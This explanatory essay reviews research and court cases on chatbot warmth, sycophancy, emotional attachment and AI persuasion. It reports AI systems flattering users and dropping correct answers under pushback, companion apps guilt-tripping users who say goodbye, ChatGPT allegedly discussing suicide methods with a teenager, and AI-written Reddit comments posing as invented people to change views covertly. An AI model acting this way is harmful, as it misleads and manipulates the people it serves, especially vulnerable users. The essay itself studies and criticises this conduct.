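The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so its effects can't be attributed to warmth alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested warmth separately in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbots' replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the tone warmer but keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and the warm models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

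The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average in its results. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the extra errors weren't just a general loss of ability. When the researchers trained two of the models to give cold, concise replies instead, errors rose by 3 points at most and in some cases fell by as much as 13. Written instructions to be warm also increased errors, but less consistently than training did.

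The warm training replies were meant to contain the same information as the originals, so the models were not simply copying mistakes from them. A likely explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to soften unwelcome truths, and the models had already learned that association from human text. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). All five models date from 2024, so developers have since had time to train against the problem.

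Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure how often Claude is sycophantic. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a software analysis of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude's replies were sycophantic in 9 percent of them. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality, perhaps because there are few agreed facts on those subjects that a chatbot could use to contradict someone. It was 18 percent when the user pushed back and 9 percent when the user didn't.

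Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships, modeled on how real users push back, and had a second copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. It tested the resulting model, Opus 4.7, by having it continue real conversations in which older models had already been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the model before it. Anthropic can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training, because other things also changed between the models. Anthropic also judged its own product with its own software. Even so, a drop of this size in a single release suggests that heavy flattery is not a fixed property of LLMs.

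Shapira and colleagues propose another way to reduce it, by subtracting points from any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making agreement more common. The penalty depends on software that can recognize agreement, which is hard to detect when an answer supports a belief only by leaving something out.

OpenAI's stated aims have also changed. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might cause distress. The version of 29 October 2026 goes further. By default, the model should approach questions objectively, and it shouldn't adopt a point of view merely because the user seems to want to hear it, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. According to a passage quoted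 in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases where people most need its abilities. A new section covers how models should use memories and earlier conversations. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these goals, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes.

OpenAI's new rules deal with flattery better than with affection. OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model should now adapt its tone to what people prefer. A user who likes endearments could presumably have them as long as the model stays accurate, and Leo would still object. Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint. He regrets that OpenAI cut back its instruction to "love humanity" along with the style guidance, because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.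 The two positions are compatible if love means acting for people's good, which a chatbot could do in a fairly dry tone.

### The world of mirrors

Leo's objection about friendship applies even to chatbots that don't flatter their users. When people replace others with AI systems that "catalog our thoughts", he writes, they create "a world of mirrors" in which everything is made "in our image and likeness". The last phrase echoes the creation story in Genesis, but here people fill the world with images of themselves. In his view, friendship means learning to relate to someone different from oneself. A system fitted to its user reflects the user's own thoughts and preferences, so it can't be a friend, and a person who relies on it misses the chance to meet others.

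The worry about friends who only mirror us is much older than computers. The Greek essayist Plutarch wrote around AD 100 that he had no use for a friend who changed when he changed and nodded when he nodded, because his shadow did that better. Aristotle called a friend "another self", meaning a second person with a life and character of his own rather than a mirror image.

*AI 'partners' are perfect. That's not what God intended for us* (Brennan, 2026) describes several students at a Los Angeles university who reportedly brought AI partners on their laptops and tablets to a meeting with their professor. The women's partners were handsome and attentive to the women's academic future, and the men's were mainly compliant. Brennan heard the story from a friend, who heard it from a barber, who heard it from the professor, so it illustrates Leo's fear but doesn't show how common such partners are.

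But "mirrors" is too strong a description of what chatbots can say, because developers can build one that disagrees with its user. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, reversed its verdict when the user objected. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. LLMs are also trained on text from millions of people, so they can offer opinions that nobody in the user's circle holds.

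Leo's argument still holds in a narrower form. A friend who disagrees has a separate life that the other person doesn't control. Friends are sometimes busy, ask for favors, take offense or leave, and people have to adjust to them. A user can often make a chatbot disagree less by instructing it to, or can switch to a more agreeable product. A developer could program a companion chatbot to sulk or to be unavailable at times, but if the chatbot has no needs, this behavior would only imitate having them, and it would look more like manipulation than friendship.

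The objection also applies only to people who *substitute* chatbots for other people, to use Leo's word. It has little force against someone who talks a problem over with a chatbot and then with her sister. People also find company in diaries and novels without having to give anything in return. Finding out whether chatbots actually displace human contact requires studies of their users.

### Whether the feeling is only simulated

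Leo has no doubt that chatbots only simulate feeling and consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, also argues, without relying on theology, that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). In an August 2025 essay, he warned against "seemingly conscious AI", which he thought developers could soon build by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory and claims to have experiences. He wants companies to avoid building it.

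The way developers produce warmth partly supports this view. Training on a few thousand examples is enough to make the same model write tenderly or brusquely. A statement like "I missed you" is also poor evidence of feeling, because an LLM can produce it when it suits the conversation, even though the model wasn't running for that user while he was away.

An explanation of how training produced a chatbot's affectionate behavior doesn't settle whether any experience accompanies it. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Human affection also has causes, in evolution and upbringing, and people don't conclude from this that it is fake. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status (whether their interests matter for their own sake). According to Business Standard, it has banned sustained and needless cruelty towards them as of November 2026. Suleyman replies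 that protecting the welfare of models is "very dangerous", because training them to believe that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, 2026). He may be right about the danger, but that wouldn't show that the models feel nothing.

Anthropic's uncertainty should not reassure someone who believes that a chatbot loves him. A model could have some kind of experience without being fond of a particular user, and training can reward affectionate words whether or not the model feels affection. That is enough to support Leo's charge of deception. The charge is weaker when people know they are talking to software and enjoy the fiction, and Leo concedes that the imitation "can be entertaining".

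Ordinary politeness is harder to classify. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its model not to pretend to know what a distressed user is going through, but in the same passage recommended opening with "I'm really sorry to hear that you've been feeling this way". That sentence doesn't deceive a user who takes it as a courtesy, but a lonely user may take it as sympathy.

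## What studies and court cases show about attachment to chatbots

Leo XIV warns that technology exploiting the human need for relationships can have "painful consequences" for individuals. A few well-documented cases would show that such harm can happen, but they wouldn't show how common it is or whether affectionate chatbots hurt more people than they comfort. Lawmakers would want to know both before acting on his request to protect people from emotional attachment.

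### How many people confide in chatbots

Survey estimates range from 4 percent to about three quarters, mostly because the pollsters asked about different things. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults what they use chatbots for. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 teenagers similar questions for *How Teens Use and View AI*. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University counted a much wider range of uses. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked teenagers whether they had ever used an AI companion. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain before an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

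| Source | Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | emotional support or advice | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teens, 13 to 17 | emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | any of seven social or personal uses | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
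| Survey cited by Zhang and colleagues | US teens | ever used an AI companion | about 75% |

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* gives the lowest figure, with 4 percent of American adults saying they used chatbots for companionship. Using them for emotional support is more common among the young, at one in five adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

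The Elon figure is higher because *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) counts seven uses, including amusing oneself and asking for advice about a friendship. Among these users, 31 percent consider their chatbot a friend, 24 percent would miss it a lot, and 11 percent would rather talk to it than to friends or family. These are roughly 8, 6 and 3 percent of all American adults online. Strong attachment is therefore unusual, but even 3 percent would be several million people.

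Records of conversations give lower figures for emotional use than surveys do, since someone who asks a chatbot for comfort once a month may send it many more messages about other things. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages, according to the newsletter forklightning, by one of the researchers who analyzed them. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports another 0.4 percent for games and role-play. For Claude, ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that 2.9 percent of 4.5 million conversations involved emotional support or personal advice, and under 0.5 percent involved companionship or role-play. Anthropic found so little romantic and sexual role-play (less than 0.1 percent) that it left role-play out of the rest of its analysis. None of these figures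 covers Character.AI or Replika, which people use specifically for companionship and role-play.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate is rough because attachment is so rare in the data that software sensitive enough to detect it also flags users who show no such attachment. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

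### Relief in the short term

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. In experiments by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In one experiment, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp recall in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that people felt less lonely mainly because they felt heard.

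If Leo's message means that the comfort itself is worthless, this is evidence against it. But a person can feel better after every conversation and still be no less lonely at the end of the year, so longer studies matter more.

### What trials over several weeks found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known of these studies. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialized slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers can't tell whether it caused either change or whether something else did,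 such as holidays or the season.

Because voices and topics were randomly assigned, their effects can be compared, and the differences were tiny. After adjusting for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. These differences were about 0.03 or 0.04 points on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4.

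People who chatted with ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reported that the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst outcomes on average. But participants chose how long to chat, and some may have chatted more because they were getting lonelier. Average use was also just over five minutes a day and the maximum was under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about a teenager who spends the whole evening with a chatbot character.

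*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) combined the trial with an analysis of how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life. Most of the sampled users stuck to neutral or practical matters. Signs of emotional dependence were concentrated among the heaviest users, roughly the top tenth. This fits the trial's results, but again doesn't establish whether heavy use causes dependence.

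Two other trials had better comparison groups. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the two groups, 183 people in all, showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. A trial of this size could have missed a small effect, or a serious one confined to a few people, but its result counts against the claim that companion chatbots are addictive for everybody.

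The largest trial comes closest to testing Leo's claim, because it varied how affectionate the chatbot was. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, made five versions of Llama, an open model, using a *steering vector*. This is a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations, in this case to make it behave more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. The versions ranged from one that joked, talked about its feelings and claimed to have life experiences to one that was cold and formal. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own lives or about politics.

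At first people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had grown. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and it was about 6 points higher among people with a relationship-seeking version than among those with a cold one. People with a relationship-seeking version were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their mood right after a conversation was about 2.5 points better, but this advantage faded over the month, and the researchers found no lasting benefit to well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, and the range of uncertainty excludes effects larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

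Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. About 23 percent of participants showed it. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would develop the pattern. When people also discussed emotional matters, the estimate was one more for every 11. The pattern is a trend in someone's ratings over four weeks, which falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction, and much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access to the chatbot.

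Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of affection, and the most effusive version put people off. This complicates Leo's phrase about chatbots "made" too affectionate, since a company might make an overly effusive chatbot more attractive by toning it down. When the researchers scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025, they found the newer ones more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the setting with the strongest effects.

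The trial also partly supports his charge of deception. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people's view of it had shifted 14 points away from tool and toward friend. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, although most still didn't believe it. They had learned nothing new about consciousness by talking to software with a different manner.

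### A year with Character.AI

Four weeks may be too short for a chatbot to displace friends. Zhang and colleagues questioned 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start generally still did a year later, and had come to confide in them more and use them more for companionship. Those who used them more heavily at that point spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

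This fits Leo's idea of a "world of mirrors", but the links are weak. The correlation-like coefficients between chatbot use and time with other people were around 0.15, and the indirect link between chatbot use and lower well-being, through less time with others, was only 0.02. The researchers also measured all three at the same follow-up. A man whose friends have moved away will see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps talk to Character.AI more, and the data would look the same as if his chatbot use had come first. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

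Studies that better isolate the chatbot's effect find less harm, while those that follow real users for longer find worse outcomes. This pattern would appear if chatbots slowly displaced contact with people over months, or if unhappy people sought out chatbots, and probably both happen.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with manipulative messages that push the user to stay. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat briefly with a companion app and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies were manipulative. The rate was highest on PolyBuzz at 59 percent, followed by Talkie at 57, Replika at 31, Character.AI at 26.5 and Chai at 13.5. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, which shows that a developer can avoid them.

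In many replies, the chatbot tried to make users feel guilty, for example by suggesting that they were leaving too soon or that it would suffer. In others it offered a secret or a selfie, and in some its character grabbed the user by the arm. The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 American adults who had just chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2.

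Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra chatting. People stayed because they were curious, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back. Many were also polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". Guilt might well work better on someone who has talked to the same character for a year than on someone who started fifteen minutes ago. Even so, these findings are probably the best evidence for Leo's view that chatbots can exploit people's need for relationships, because they show commercial products imitating feelings to keep users who have just said they want to leave. It is less clear how much of this the companies intended, since a model that has learned from romantic fiction could produce clinging farewells without anyone asking for them.

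### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many of them with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that they had designed the product to hook children, that its characters had drawn her son into romantic and sexual conversations, and that he withdrew from his family and ordinary life as he became attached. According to the complaint, in their last exchange the character told him to come home to her.

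Character.AI and Google denied liability and asked the court to dismiss the suit. In May 2025 the judge let most of it go ahead and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the Constitution. A judge considering a request to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would justify a claim, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. The court will probably never decide that, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms.

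Leo met Garcia in November 2025. Lamb mentions the meeting in his report on the message, just before describing the pope's call for governments and international bodies to act. As Garcia tells it, her son's case fits the message very closely, because the chatbot character was affectionate and always available, and the family had little idea what was going on.

Adam Raine's case is different because he was using ChatGPT, a general assistant he had first used for schoolwork. Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help write a note.

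OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had not caused his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Both accounts could be largely accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still say something terrible in between. OpenAI had admitted on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By the end of 2025 the court had made no findings in the case.

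Many more suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one by a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI with the same lawyers, and private plaintiffs brought five more complaints. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The growing number of suits shows that lawyers and state officials think they can win, but it doesn't add proof that chatbots caused the alleged harm.

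Even a much longer list of deaths would not show how often chatbots fail people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With that many people in danger, some would die even if ChatGPT always answered perfectly, and their families would find the conversations. Anyone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue. The cases are better evidence of how a chatbot can fail someone, which the families' lawyers can document message by message.

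### Users' grief for GPT-4o

People attached to a chatbot can also be hurt when it changes or disappears. In 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the chatbot, and many users reacted with something like grief. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT almost overnight. Users complained that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

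When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Those users protested loudly. Some held online farewells or wrote to Altman describing the model as a companion, partner or source of support, and several were bitter that the retirement date, 13 February, was the day before Valentine's Day. Nobody has measured how many grieved or for how long. In the Elon survey, 38 percent of those who use AI for social or personal purposes agreed they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with it.

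OpenAI had a reason to prefer the newer models. Clinicians it consulted judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. These were OpenAI's own tests and definitions, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If the improvement is real, many of the people who mourned GPT-4o lost it partly because of the qualities they loved. Leo asks for rules to protect people from attachment but doesn't discuss those who are already attached. For them, suddenly losing the chatbot may be the most painful consequence, and withdrawing it gradually with plenty of warning would be kinder.

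### Chatbots as spiritual advisers

Some people ask chatbots for help they might once have sought from a priest. In September 2026, Barone's *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance*, in the *National Catholic Reporter*, covered a new report on people who turn to AI for guidance on relationships, morality, grief, spirituality and the meaning of life. According to the headline, experts fear that these users will become emotionally dependent. The same month, *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (DeRose, 2026) described them as a small but devoted group compared with the many who use AI to get work done.

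In *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, DeSteno (2026) describes studies led by Helen Zheng and Liane Young, which found that more religious people were more likely to credit chatbots with moral authority. They also asked chatbots for moral guidance more often, even after accounting for how often they sought such advice from anyone. The researchers don't yet know why. The result is uncomfortable for the pope, because the people most inclined to treat AI as the "oracle" he warns about may be churchgoing Catholics.

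ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that seekers like getting spiritual insights without being judged. In *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026), Shipley, a scholar of religion, observes that AI is starting to help people interpret their lives, a role that once belonged to therapists, spiritual advisers and religious communities. But a good confessor sometimes judges, and he knows the person in front of him. Anthropic also found that Claude was most sycophantic about spirituality, so people who want a chatbot to examine their conscience may find that it often agrees with them instead.

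### Who benefits and who is at risk

The strongest case for chatbots concerns people who have nobody else. A widower who can't sleep at three in the morning is not choosing between a chatbot and a friend. Among 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 told researchers in a study published in 2024 that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. This was their own account, with no comparison group, but it deserves about as much weight as the accounts in the lawsuits. More than half of British adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family, according to a poll reported in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. (They may have found it more helpful because it agreed with them.)

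The evidence is better for chatbots built for treatment. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used it or went on a waiting list. Depressed users' symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than in the waiting group. Clinicians had helped to write the training material and staff watched the conversations for danger, safeguards that Character.AI did not offer Sewell Setzer. The trial shows that a warm chatbot can help people when it is supervised. Kirk and colleagues may have found no lasting benefit because their participants came from the general population, and most had no serious problem for a chatbot to relieve.

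American public opinion is more negative than these results. In June 2026, 39 percent of Americans thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19 percent thought they do more to help, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, were the most pessimistic, with 49 percent saying they do more to hurt. But in Pew's February survey, few people said chatbots affected their own happiness or relationships, for better or worse. People may be judging from news about other users, or they may not notice a change in themselves, as Leo would suspect.

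The danger looks greatest for people who use chatbots for hours, who were already lonely, or who are in a mental health crisis. Fang and colleagues also found more loneliness among people who tend to become strongly attached to others, and more dependence among those who trusted the chatbot most. Teenagers are the most worrying group, and researchers know least about them. The trials by Fang, Kirk and their colleagues enrolled adults, for good ethical reasons, while the two best-known deaths were of boys aged 14 and 16. For most adults, a few minutes a day with an affectionate chatbot seems to do little lasting harm or good, but it would be rash to assume the same for lonely teenagers without comparable evidence.

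## Whether chatbots persuade people covertly

According to Leo XIV, chatbots are proving "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion through continuous optimization of personalized interaction". He is claiming that chatbots persuade well, that people don't notice, and that chatbots do it by constantly adjusting to each user. Chatbots do persuade well, at least for a while. They can also do it unnoticed, though the best evidence for this comes from people who had asked for a recommendation. Adjusting to each user seems to matter much less than Leo thinks.

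### How far a conversation moves people

Two large studies came out seven weeks before the message. The larger one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* and tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side in the average setup. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept 36 to 42 percent of the change.

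Models are less effective at changing people's minds about candidates. In the second study, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the shift lasted a month. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved voters too. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had a settled view.

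Bailey and Torres (2025) point out in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of political ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. Few of these people would have changed their vote, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris still prefers Trump. The comparison also depends on the ad. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found no difference in persuasive effect between a chatbot and campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds.

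Newer models have beaten expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set them against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7 pence, and a model raised it by 21 pence.

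Five to ten months later, though, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no sign that what worked on attitudes also worked on behavior.

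### Facts count for more than personal data

Leo seems to imagine a chatbot that studies its user and keeps adjusting its approach. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a direct comparison between this and other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
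| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with software that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |

The personal information included people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. Using it never increased persuasion by more than one point. Moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

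Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is only a correlation, but a contest between models and human debaters provides better evidence. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against them.

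In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal data about the participant. GPT-4 with this data was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 percent of the pairs where one side did better, which seems to support Leo. But this comparison also replaces the human with a model, so isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference there, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49 percent increase in the odds of agreement, with a range of uncertainty from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase. Personal data may well have helped GPT-4, but 900 people were too few to tell. The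 result is compatible with the small gain in the much larger British experiments.

Other studies also disagree about personalization. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, did find gains, but in one test matching an appeal to people's politics was worth only about $2 of a possible $100 donation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found no benefit from demographic data but expected that one might appear with better models or methods. The experiments gave models only a few facts about a stranger. Personalization might work better for a chatbot with a year of notes about someone's worries, or for one that the user has become attached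 to.

Leo's account of the mechanism is more plausible if "personalized" just means that the chatbot responds to what the person has said, since conversations clearly persuade people more than fixed messages do. "Continuous optimization" also describes one of the methods in the table fairly well. At every turn, the model generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open models considerably more persuasive but added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial ones. Nothing suggests that ordinary chatbots choose their replies this way. Leo is therefore partly right about the mechanism, but he leaves out the most important part, which is how many claims a model can make in a few minutes.

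### Why the most persuasive models make more errors

Pushing models to make more claims also makes them less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, models made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30 percent wrong. Across all setups, they averaged fewer than 6 claims and got 16 percent wrong.

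The errors are probably a byproduct of having to keep producing claims, because a model will use up the well-supported ones and continue with weaker ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

In the debating experiments, people were hardly more likely to suspect lying when a larger share of the claims was false, and accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well. The errors may also favor one side, since models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Leo treats persuasion and inaccuracy as separate dangers, but these findings suggest that a company that trains a model to be more persuasive will probably also make it less accurate.

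### The secret experiment on Reddit

Most of this persuasion was not covert. Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People in the debating experiments didn't learn whether their partner was human, but they could see that the partner was arguing with them.

Researchers at the University of Zurich came much closer to what Leo describes. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they checked the comments for harmful content before posting but did not tell members or moderators about the experiment. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reported that the forum had 3.8 million members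 and that the accounts made more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts posed as a Black man who disliked the Black Lives Matter movement, a counselor for trauma victims or a survivor of sexual assault, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For some comments, another model first used the recipient's old posts to guess their age, gender and politics.

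Members of r/changemyview award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. This result is weaker than it seems because many human comments on the forum are brief or careless, which makes the ordinary human rate easy to beat. The people awarding deltas had also come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, and some may have been persuaded by testimony they would have dismissed had they known it was invented. The draft had not been peer reviewed, and the university told 404 Media that the results would remain unpublished.

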